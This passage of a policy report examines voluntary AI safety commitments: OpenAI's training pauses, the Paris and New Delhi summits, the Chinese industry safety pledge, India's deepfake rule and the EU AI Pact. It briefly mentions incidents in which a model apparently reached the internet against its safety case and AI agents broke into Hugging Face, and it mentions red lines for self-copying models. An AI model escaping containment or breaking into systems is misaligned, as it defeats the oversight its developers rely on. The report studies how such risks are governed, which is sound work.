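Only one of OpenAI's six halts, on 7 August, clearly followed from a threshold in a framework. The others came after incidents or unexpected behaviour, and the largest, in September, began with an event that OpenAI's written safety argument had assumed could not happen. Anthropic's partial pause seems to fit the same pattern, so the incidents probably caused most of the halts. OpenAI would very likely not have paused training for two weeks without the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved had not reached the level at which its framework restricted development.

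The frameworks still affected how companies halted. The "Critical" threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act before Astra had done any damage, and gave the public a term the company had defined in advance. In September, the safety case's written assumption that the model could not reach the internet made it harder for staff to treat the event as a minor fault and carry on.

The Seoul summit deserves less credit, because OpenAI already had its framework, including the threshold it applied to Astra, before the summit. None of OpenAI's three posts on Astra from August and 1 September mentions the Seoul commitments.

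No company has yet faced the situation covered by the hardest Seoul promise, in which no safeguard is good enough. Each time OpenAI restarted, it had judged within weeks that its new safeguards were sufficient. These short pauses are still relevant to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. OpenAI stopped some of its training while its closest rival said publicly that it saw no need to, and OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. Short pauses were evidently manageable, at least for a company in a strong position, but nobody has tested one that lasts six months.

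OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's view. Around the start of December it proposed that leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems. It cited its September pause as an example of putting safety first despite the competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI said the thresholds should be common so that careful companies would not end up commercially worse off than careless ones.

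## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: from safety to access and growth

The Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. France and India co-chaired that summit, according to Business Standard (2025), and India hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. At these two meetings, governments largely stopped writing about severe risk and turned to access, jobs and growth, and the promises they collected from companies shifted in the same way.

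### What governments wrote about danger

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted the references to AI safety in the four summits' declarations:

| Summit | References to safety | Who endorsed the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the European Union at the time |
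| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the European Union |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 88 countries and organisations at launch, later 92 |

These counts probably understate the change. The six for Paris seem to include two uses of "safe" in lists of desirable qualities and one in the name of the Bletchley summit. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The full Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) uses the word "risks" once, where governments promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They gave more space to digital divides, energy use, market concentration and the future of work.

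The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its closest statement is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The governments did not specify which aspects, so the phrase could cover anything from a cyberattack on a hospital to a biological weapon. They also did not mention Bletchley or Seoul.

### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, while China and India signed it. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries and two international bodies as signatories, but Climate Action gives 61 countries.

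Britain objected that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not "go far enough to address the concerns around AI's impact on national security". Singh and colleagues take the American position from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he wanted governments to talk about AI's opportunities and warned that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), he also spoke of "hand-wringing about safety".

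Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. According to Singh and colleagues, the institutes now test for threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas earlier concerns had included bias and freedom of speech. Government testers kept working on severe risks after the declarations dropped them.

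### A deadline that nobody raised

The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention that the companies' frameworks had just fallen due, or how many companies had published one. Nothing in the statement suggests that anyone at the summit reviewed the frameworks. Non-profits such as METR and the Midas Project counted how many had been published.

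Governments missed an easy opportunity to press Mistral AI, which had published no framework when its own government hosted the Paris summit. Even a brief public question from the hosts would have embarrassed the company somewhat.

The signatories promised to "follow up on our commitments" at four other meetings over the next year, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China. In context, these were the governments' own commitments on access, energy and jobs. Some had dates. For example, the head of the International Energy Agency announced that it would launch an observatory on AI's energy use on 10 April, two months after the summit. Companies' safety promises got no new date. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that the summit's emphasis on opportunity had disappointed some civil society groups, and called the future of such standards an open question.

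Paris did bring one new tool for checking companies. Three days before the summit, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting system for the code of conduct that the G7 issued in 2023. According to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* (2025), each company describes its own practices in an online form, and the OECD publishes the report. Nobody audits the answers. Brookings researchers, working with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, have evaluated the reports and suggested improvements. The OECD is working on a second version of the system that would adopt some of these suggestions.

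### Seven themes in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series in a developing country, and it was enormous. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000. Brookings describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The declaration itself is short and has seven themes, each with one or more projects attached. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text:

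| Theme | Projects attached to it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on affordable access to the basic resources for AI |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, tests and good practice |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
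| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a workforce guide |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and an infrastructure guide |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times. Governments mostly "take note" of the projects, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without joining it. This wording was useful for the charter, which only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed, according to Singh and colleagues. More than three times as many could sign a declaration that takes note of it.

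Singh and colleagues report that the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluating systems in developing countries. The Trusted AI Commons in the declaration looks like the same project under another name, so the word "safety" may have been dropped during drafting.

By 21 February, the day after the summit closed, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The embassy lists 89: 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agency for rural development. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives 91, and Brookings' figures in March imply 92. The United States and every other G7 member signed, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

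### Why the refusers changed their minds

Brookings suggests the American signature might show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had told the same summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

Voluntary wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The more important difference is probably that in Paris governments reaffirmed their commitment to start a United Nations dialogue on governing AI and an international scientific panel, while the New Delhi text has nothing on either. The New Delhi text also suited American commercial policy. The American delegation came to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models, and a declaration about spreading AI widely does not conflict with that aim.

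Britain's change of mind is harder to explain. It objected that the Paris statement had too little on national security, but it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which has hardly more. Britain may have cared more about keeping in step with Washington than about this objection, though no British document confirms this.

### What the developers promised

On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen participating developers. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The seven foreign companies had all signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Its list includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

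The companies made two promises:

- *Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage*. Each company is to analyse how people use its AI and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, for example as the share of conversations about coding. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives the purpose as evidence for policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change.
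- *Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations*. Companies are to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures, particularly underrepresented ones.

Fortune (2026) described the two promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The heading is generous, because neither promise concerns the weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control that the same companies had addressed in Seoul, though better testing in Tamil could protect a Tamil speaker who asks a chatbot about medicine.

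According to the Asia Group, the promise on usage data calls for companies to publish by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. As with the Seoul frameworks, anyone will then be able to see whether a company has published something, but a single chart might be enough to keep the promise. The promise on languages is vaguer. It seems to set no number of languages and no standard for models to reach, so a company could add one language to its tests and claim to have kept the promise.

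Companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's form, so they would mostly be reporting on themselves. An outside check may come from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings developers together with researchers and campaigners. In *Building Momentum*, a post from the week after the summit, it promised to track what companies and governments had agreed at all four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". The post also says the New Delhi Declaration emphasizes usage data and multilingual models, but those subjects are in the companies' commitments, not the declaration. A tracker would therefore first have to sort out who had promised what.

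A company that publishes nothing faces at most an awkward moment in Geneva, and only if the Swiss hosts raise the matter.

### What the companies were already doing

Two of the leading signatories had published usage data well before New Delhi. Anthropic started its Economic Index, which analyses anonymised conversations with its Claude models, in February 2025. OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. For these companies the pledge meant continuing existing work, so further reports from them before Geneva will be weak evidence that it worked. A first report from a smaller signatory would be stronger evidence.

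Anthropic had also begun work on better training data for ten widely spoken Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, about six months before the summit, The Decoder reported. It opened an office in Bengaluru alongside the summit. At the summit, OpenAI signed up as the first customer of a new data centre business run by the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. Companies with plans like these need models that work in Indian languages, whether or not they have pledged to build them. Usage figures are also good publicity, and outsiders cannot easily check what a company left out because only the company holds the conversations behind them.

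The promises still have some value. Chemical firms under Responsible Care seem to have improved where they already had a reason to act, and governments need these figures. A labour ministry trying to work out which jobs AI is changing has few other sources as direct as the developers' own records.

### How good the language tests are

The language promise could do more, because companies have more to improve. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it "a massive step forward" and credit years of research and advocacy. They also worry that it could become a box-checking exercise, because existing tests are poor. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one standard test.

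Translating English tests does not solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test written for Western users and translated into Hindi may contain no questions about it. A model could then score well and still give bad answers to the patients most likely to use it. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, instead built a set of tests, called Samiksha, with Indian community health workers, who know which terms people use and how long an answer they want.

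Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to be able to run such tests without a company's permission, and they want companies to publish detailed results regularly. If the Geneva summit asked signatories for a table of scores by language, outsiders could compare scores from year to year.

### A binding rule from the same government

On 10 February 2026, nine days before the companies made their promises, the Indian government issued a rule on AI-generated content, including deepfakes. It took effect on 20 February. Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, notes that this gave online platforms ten days to comply. The rule amends regulations of 2021, and its main duties are specific:

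- A platform must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a government notification.
- AI-generated pictures and video that are otherwise lawful must carry a clear label, and AI-generated audio must begin with a spoken disclosure.
- Platforms must embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool or platform behind the content, where this is technically feasible, and must not let users remove it or the label.
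- Large social media platforms must ask users before publication whether their content is AI-generated, and use technical means to check the answer.

SCC Online (2026) sets out the labelling duties, and Lexplosion, an Indian legal technology company, describes the checks on users. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that platforms must comply with the new duties to keep this protection, so a platform that ignores them may be held liable in court for its users' deepfakes.

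India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology corrected two of the rule's references to the country's criminal codes in its *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, which also confirm the notification's number and date. Such errors matter because a court may have to apply the rule.

Companies had also promised labelling in Washington in 2023 and reaffirmed that promise in Seoul. India turned part of it into a binding rule for the platforms that distribute the content, with a consequence for breaking it. Google and Meta, which run some of the largest platforms in India, signed the New Delhi commitments in the month the rule took effect. The rule may be hard to enforce because platforms must recognise AI-generated content that users fail to disclose. It covers deception and unlawful content and, like the declaration, does not address severe risk.

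### Whether the change of subject was a retreat

Some critics found the summit weak even on the harms that AI already causes. Amnesty International said that the summit had brought no concrete commitments to halt "destructive practices" such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Amnesty argued that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules. Gulf Daily News reported that analysts had doubted beforehand that the summit would bring concrete commitments, partly because promises at earlier summits had been vague.

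The case for the change starts from the fact that most of the countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developer and cannot make one test a model or withhold it. They can influence whether AI works in their languages, how it affects their workers and whether they can afford it. Singh and colleagues argue that these are legitimate aims for international cooperation and should not have to wait until safety questions are settled. They also object to rules shaped mainly by the leading developers, which fairly describes the Seoul text, since it drew on three developers' own frameworks.

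This is a good argument for adding subjects to the agenda, but a weaker one for dropping severe risk. An engineered disease would also affect countries without a frontier developer, and poorer countries would probably be less able to cope with it. The two subjects also need not compete for much time. There was plenty of discussion of safety in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* and fifteen research institutions from developing countries and elsewhere launched a network for research on trustworthy AI. Governments could have kept all seven themes and added a sentence asking the Seoul signatories to account for their frameworks.

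Promises on the new subjects were no firmer. Governments took note of the charter on access, much as they had noted the Seoul commitments a year earlier. Even Singh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to India's approach, ask whether the Global AI Impact Commons will join a "growing catalogue of well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives".

Before the summit, an Indian minister proposed judging its success by the lives it improved, not by the number of declarations (Press Information Bureau, 2025). This standard is humane but very hard to apply, because AI will spread through Indian farms and clinics regardless, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit. The government also collected a mass pledge on responsible use from citizens around the summit, and its effect is hard to measure for the same reason.

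## Shanghai: Chinese developers' safety commitments

No Chinese developer is on the published list of companies that made promises in New Delhi, and only three (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) accepted the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made a safety pledge in China, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Chinese companies also have legal duties on AI, some of which predate the pledge, so it is hard to tell what the pledge changed.

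The AI Industry Alliance of China organised the pledge. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as signatories. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) adds DeepSeek. Zhipu must also have signed, because Singer says 16 of the 17 signatories had not made this kind of promise before, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed in Seoul.

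Singer doubts that lack of interest kept the other Chinese companies from joining the Seoul commitments, because the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. He points out that China often starts a domestic version of an international project before joining it. For example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. In January 2025 he hoped that more Chinese firms would accept the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days later, but Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent did not.

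### Clause by clause against Seoul

The pledge had six commitments in 2024, and a revision in 2025 added a seventh.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named leader for safety, with specialist teams | People and resources to carry out the company's framework |
| Risk limits | Each company sets "realistic security and safety risk baselines" | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk and monitors how close its models come |
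| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update, and reliability tests in fields such as healthcare and law | Risk assessment across a model's life, including before release |
| A risk that no safeguard can contain | Nothing | No development or release |
| Data | Defences against tampering with training data; encryption and access controls for business data | Nothing specific |
| Security | Attack drills and an emergency plan for the systems that run the AI | Protection of unreleased model weights |
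| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | Nothing specific |
| Openness | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's uses, limits and risks | A published safety framework, and an explanation of any part that outsiders play |
| Research | Frontier safety; since 2025, misuse in high-risk settings | Risks to society |
| Cooperation | Since 2025, international dialogue and AI training for the public | Sharing information with other companies and governments |
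| Deadline | None | February 2025 |

Singer found some identical wording in the two texts and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The largest difference is that only the Seoul signatories promised to stop if they could not control a serious risk. If tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and no safeguard worked, a Seoul signatory would have to keep its promise not to release the model. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to have a procedure for such risks, and could release the model after following it. Singer suggests that the Chinese text omitted red lines because they looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted AI to drive economic growth and was wary of seeming to overregulate.

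The Chinese text is broader in other areas. Its clause on open-source models matters because several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, but the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to the company. The text includes no promise to protect model weights, which makes sense for a company that releases its weights but less sense for one that keeps its best models closed.

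### The revision in 2025

The World AI Conference is an annual event in Shanghai with strong government backing. Before the 2025 conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it an early test of whether Chinese leaders' interest in frontier safety would lead to concrete commitments. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released a revised version of the pledge at the conference on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities and research institutes, including CAICT, that serves as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes.

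Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, compares the two versions of the commitments in its *Special Edition* (2025). The first five did not change, and the seventh, on international cooperation, is new. The sixth, on research, now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields" and studying how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but it does not define those risks. The revision also removed the sixth commitment's references to AI agents and robots, a year before agents broke into Hugging Face.

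By then Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had also joined, bringing the total to 22. But these five are mainly known for phones, cybersecurity and telecoms equipment, and none is a leading developer of frontier models.

It is unclear whether any company signed the revised text. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader commenting below the article calls this misleading because the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign. The reader adds that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were keeping the original promises.

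The revised text partly supports the commenter, because CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, launched it. Concordia AI also says that CAICT's website for the pledge covers six commitments, as the 2024 version did. So DeepSeek's absence may mean little. But none of these accounts shows that any company has accepted the new seventh commitment or the broader sixth one.

There is no sign that the commitments were revised again at the 2026 conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists the main results, including an agreement by 29 countries to found a World AI Cooperation Organization and investment deals worth 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion), but does not mention the commitments. CnAISDA held a closed-door session on frontier safety on 18 July. An account by the Institute for AI International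 Governance at Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), covers tests, standards and a scale for rating safety capability, but not the commitments.

### Who checks

CAICT promotes the pledge, collects evidence about it and tests models. The revised text makes companies "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" but does not specify an inspector or a penalty.

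In March 2025 CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carried out the commitments. By July its website had brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", without detail on what individual companies did. The summaries did not show, for instance, which signatories red-team their models, how often they do it or what they find.

CAICT's tests could show more about developers' safety practices. On 24 November 2025 it published a 58-page safety report and an evaluation of coding models. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. A bad result also wouldn't prove that a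 company had broken its commitments, because they set no pass mark.

Still, these promises may carry more weight than a similar text would in the West. Singer notes that the industry ministry guides the alliance, and that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. The alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 also contributed to China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A signatory might therefore treat the 2024 text as a sign of what the law will later require.

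### What the signatories do

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index includes three companies that signed the Chinese pledge. The table compares them with the two lowest-scoring companies that signed only in Seoul. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Pledges | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Both | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
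| Alibaba | Chinese | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| xAI | Seoul | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Seoul | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The F grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to the pledge, because all three Chinese companies had promised red-teaming. The category covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release, and the panel found little to grade at any of the three. Zhipu and Alibaba did better on current harms, partly because that grade draws on how models perform in standard safety tests. Both received a C-, above Meta's D-. Zhipu's additional promises in Seoul made almost no difference to its overall score.

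Like the scores for the White House promises, the index relies heavily on published documents, so a company that reports to its regulator in private gets little credit for it. The institute gives its panel a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. The panel gave companies without a safety framework some credit for signing commitments, though one member dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so their credit was presumably for the Chinese pledge.

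In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin similarly writes that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter and not as a research priority of their own. He bases this on conversations, not a survey. Several people told him that US chip export controls leave developers with too little computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, but thorough tests do use a lot of computing power.

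In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The lab's researchers tested 18 models against it, so some testing is clearly affordable. The framework is the nearest Chinese equivalent to those that companies promised in Seoul, and Elmgren and colleagues call it a significant step forward. However, it does not commit any company to anything, and although the lab belongs to CnAISDA, the pledge CnAISDA released the same month has no red lines.

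The most concrete signs of change at companies came in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, and in October a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. These steps came almost two years after the pledge, which does not mention staged releases. Zhipu may have had other reasons for caution, since Reuters and the Financial Times had reported in July that the government was considering tighter export controls on advanced models.

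### The laws beside the pledge

Three sets of binding rules overlap with the pledge or go beyond it:

- *Registration.* Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt companies that only develop a model or use it internally.
- *Labelling.* Since September 2025, AI-generated content must carry labels that people can notice and hidden ones in the file's metadata.
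- *Human-like services.* Rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026.

Labelling is the easiest practice to attribute. The pledge does not mention it, so the law is a much better explanation for labels on Chinese services. Regulation also better explains changes to human-like AI. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the new rules approached. Nobody has documented a company making a comparable change because of the pledge.

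The commitments on data and infrastructure largely repeat existing legal duties. China's 2021 personal information law required companies to protect personal data with measures such as encryption and access limits, and the 2017 Cybersecurity Law required network operators to have emergency plans. The Cybersecurity Law has since gained a clause on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets this as a sign of continued policy attention.

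Testing is harder to attribute, because both the pledge and the registration rules call for it. Registration came 16 months earlier and is backed by a regulator, so it probably explains most tests of what a chatbot tells the public. Graylin found that officials were mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. If so, registration gives companies little reason to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon or escape human control. This may be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

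The pledge could therefore explain the disclosures on CAICT's website better than the law does, since they exist because CAICT asked for them. It could also better explain testing for severe risks, which the 2025 revision encourages, but the index found almost nothing to grade in that area.

No published study compares signatories with similar Chinese companies that did not sign, or compares the signatories' practice before and after December 2024. Knowing when each company set up its safety team would also help, since the pledge requires one. CAICT presumably has some of this information from the companies whose practices it summarised. If it published their answers with company names and dates, outsiders could at least check which practices began after the pledge.

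## Pledges by people and companies that use AI

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government collected pledges from ordinary people as well as from developers. Guinness World Records' *Most pledges received for an AI responsibility campaign in 24 hours* (2026) counts 250,946 pledges in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on 16 February. The government's IndiaAI programme and the Indian arm of the chipmaker Intel, which organised the campaign, had aimed for 5,000.

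Signers promised to use AI "in a safe, responsible, and people-first way", avoid misuse and false information, respect privacy, reduce bias and keep learning. Hardly any of these promises is specific enough for anyone to show that a signer broke it. The pledge existed only in English, although that same week developers promised better tests for underrepresented languages.

Participants registered on a website, entered a one-time code, answered a few questions about using AI responsibly in particular situations, submitted the pledge and received a digital badge (Voice&Data, 2026). There were no entry requirements. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said "we reached out to schools and colleges" (The Statesman, *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026 enters Guinness World Records*, 2026). The total is therefore better evidence of how many students colleges can mobilise in a day than of how Indians use AI.

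In the Press Information Bureau's *Guinness Record Marks India’s AI Resolve* (2026), the government called the pledge "symbolic, yet practical" but described no plan to find out whether signers behaved differently afterwards. The organisers had a phone number or email address for every signer and had already asked them questions about particular situations. They could easily have asked signers similar questions six months later, along with students who had not signed.

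### A business pledge signed mostly by developers

Companies have also made pledges about using AI. On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments, South Korea's science minister announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a forum alongside the summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists 14 companies. Six are South Korean (Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, Naver, Kakao, KT and LG AI Research), and the others are Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce. Cisco joined in August 2024.

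The first part of the text is headed "Ensuring responsible development and use of AI", but most of the duties under it are for developers. Companies promise to research safer models, manage risks in "AI development", cooperate with AI safety institutes and work on watermarks. In the other two parts, they promise to help small firms, train specialists and offer AI services to vulnerable groups. They also promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, which they would have done anyway. The day before, eight of the 14 companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, which include a deadline and thresholds. The business pledge has no deadline and no clause on reporting or checking.

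Right after the announcement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the forum that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology, and that companies need to teach their workers to use it safely. If he is right, promises by deployers matter more than promises by developers. But the signers did not specifically promise to teach their own staff to use AI safely.

### The EU's AI Pact

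The European Union's AI Pact is much closer to a real pledge for deployers. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its duties apply only after a transitional period. The Pact is a way for companies to start early. EU AI Office (2024), the European Commission's own office for AI, set out three core commitments that every signer accepts:

- adopt a strategy for governing AI, both to encourage its use in the organisation and to prepare for the Act;
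- list, as far as feasible, the AI systems it provides or uses in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk, such as hiring;
- teach staff about AI.

Deployers can choose from seven further commitments. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications, for example, could promise to have people oversee the system, to give rejected applicants a clear explanation of the AI's part in the decision, and to inform workers' representatives about AI used on staff. Signers agree to make "best efforts", and the further commitments apply only "to the extent feasible". The European Commission says the pledges are not legally binding.

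The Pact improves on the White House commitments of 2023 by specifying when each promise ends, which is when the relevant part of a named law starts to apply. The White House commitments last until unspecified regulations replace them. Signers of the Pact also agree to report on the outcome after twelve months.

About 700 companies had shown interest in the EU AI Pact by its launch on 25 September 2024, according to Euronews (2024). Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* counted 115 signers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or Mistral. Meta said it might join later. The Commission's later list of more than 230 signers includes IKEA, Porsche and a ferry operator, but still not Meta or Mistral.

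Few signers of the EU's AI Pact are purely users of AI. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports that 18% of signers, or roughly 40 companies, only deploy AI, while 63% both provide and deploy it. About seven in ten signers work in software, IT services, cloud computing or telecoms.

### What the Pact's first reports contain

By 15 December 2025 the AI Office had received 105 reports. That is fewer than half of the signers, but a report is not due until a year after a company joins, and the Commission did not announce how many were due. If nearly all of the 105 came from the first 115 signers, then nearly all of that group reported, a far better response than most other government pledges have had.

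The Commission's claim that all signers had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments is harder to accept, because more than half had not yet sent a report. The Commission may have asked them in some other way, but it did not explain. Starting a process is also easy, since a first meeting about AI strategy could count.

The Commission added that more than half of signers had "gone beyond their commitments" on human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency. Euronews reported at the launch that more than half had signed additional pledges, including on human oversight, so the Commission's figure may count extra promises made in 2024 rather than extra work done by 2025. Neither the announcement nor the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* gives results for individual companies.

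The reports showed strong progress on teaching staff about AI, with training programmes and guidelines for everyday use. Companies had reasons besides the pledge to do this, because the Act's duty on AI literacy had applied since February 2025 and training saves time. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026) describes a discussion of London School of Economics research, which found that employees using AI saved about five hours a week without training and eleven with it. Lam works for Jus Mundi, a legal research company that signed the Pact. She writes that many signers relied on teams they had built to comply with the EU's privacy law, so the voluntary effort drew heavily on work done for an older, binding law.

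The Act was going to require many of these practices anyway, so the Pact could at most lead companies to adopt them sooner. The Pact's clearest documented effect is on the law. In their reports, signers raised concerns about the cost of compliance and the lack of timely guidance, and the Commission says this feedback contributed to its proposal to simplify the Act.

### Does a written code change decisions?

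Neither the Indian campaign nor the Pact produced a comparison between people who had accepted the principles and people who hadn't. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) made such a comparison for software developers, using the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body.

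The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

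Each person then worked through 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Most came from dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum. In one, the developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests.

The code made no statistically significant difference to responses in any scenario, among students or professionals. About 10% of the professionals who saw the code would have taken the data home, compared with 11% of those who did not. In the Volkswagen scenario, the counts imply that 43% of professionals who saw the code would have built the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who did not.

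The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a gap on a single scenario would have to be nearly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. On a scenario about collecting user data, the groups differed in the same direction among professionals (by 13 points) and students (by 16 points). That may be chance, since it was the clearest difference among 11 scenarios, but a larger study might have found an effect there.

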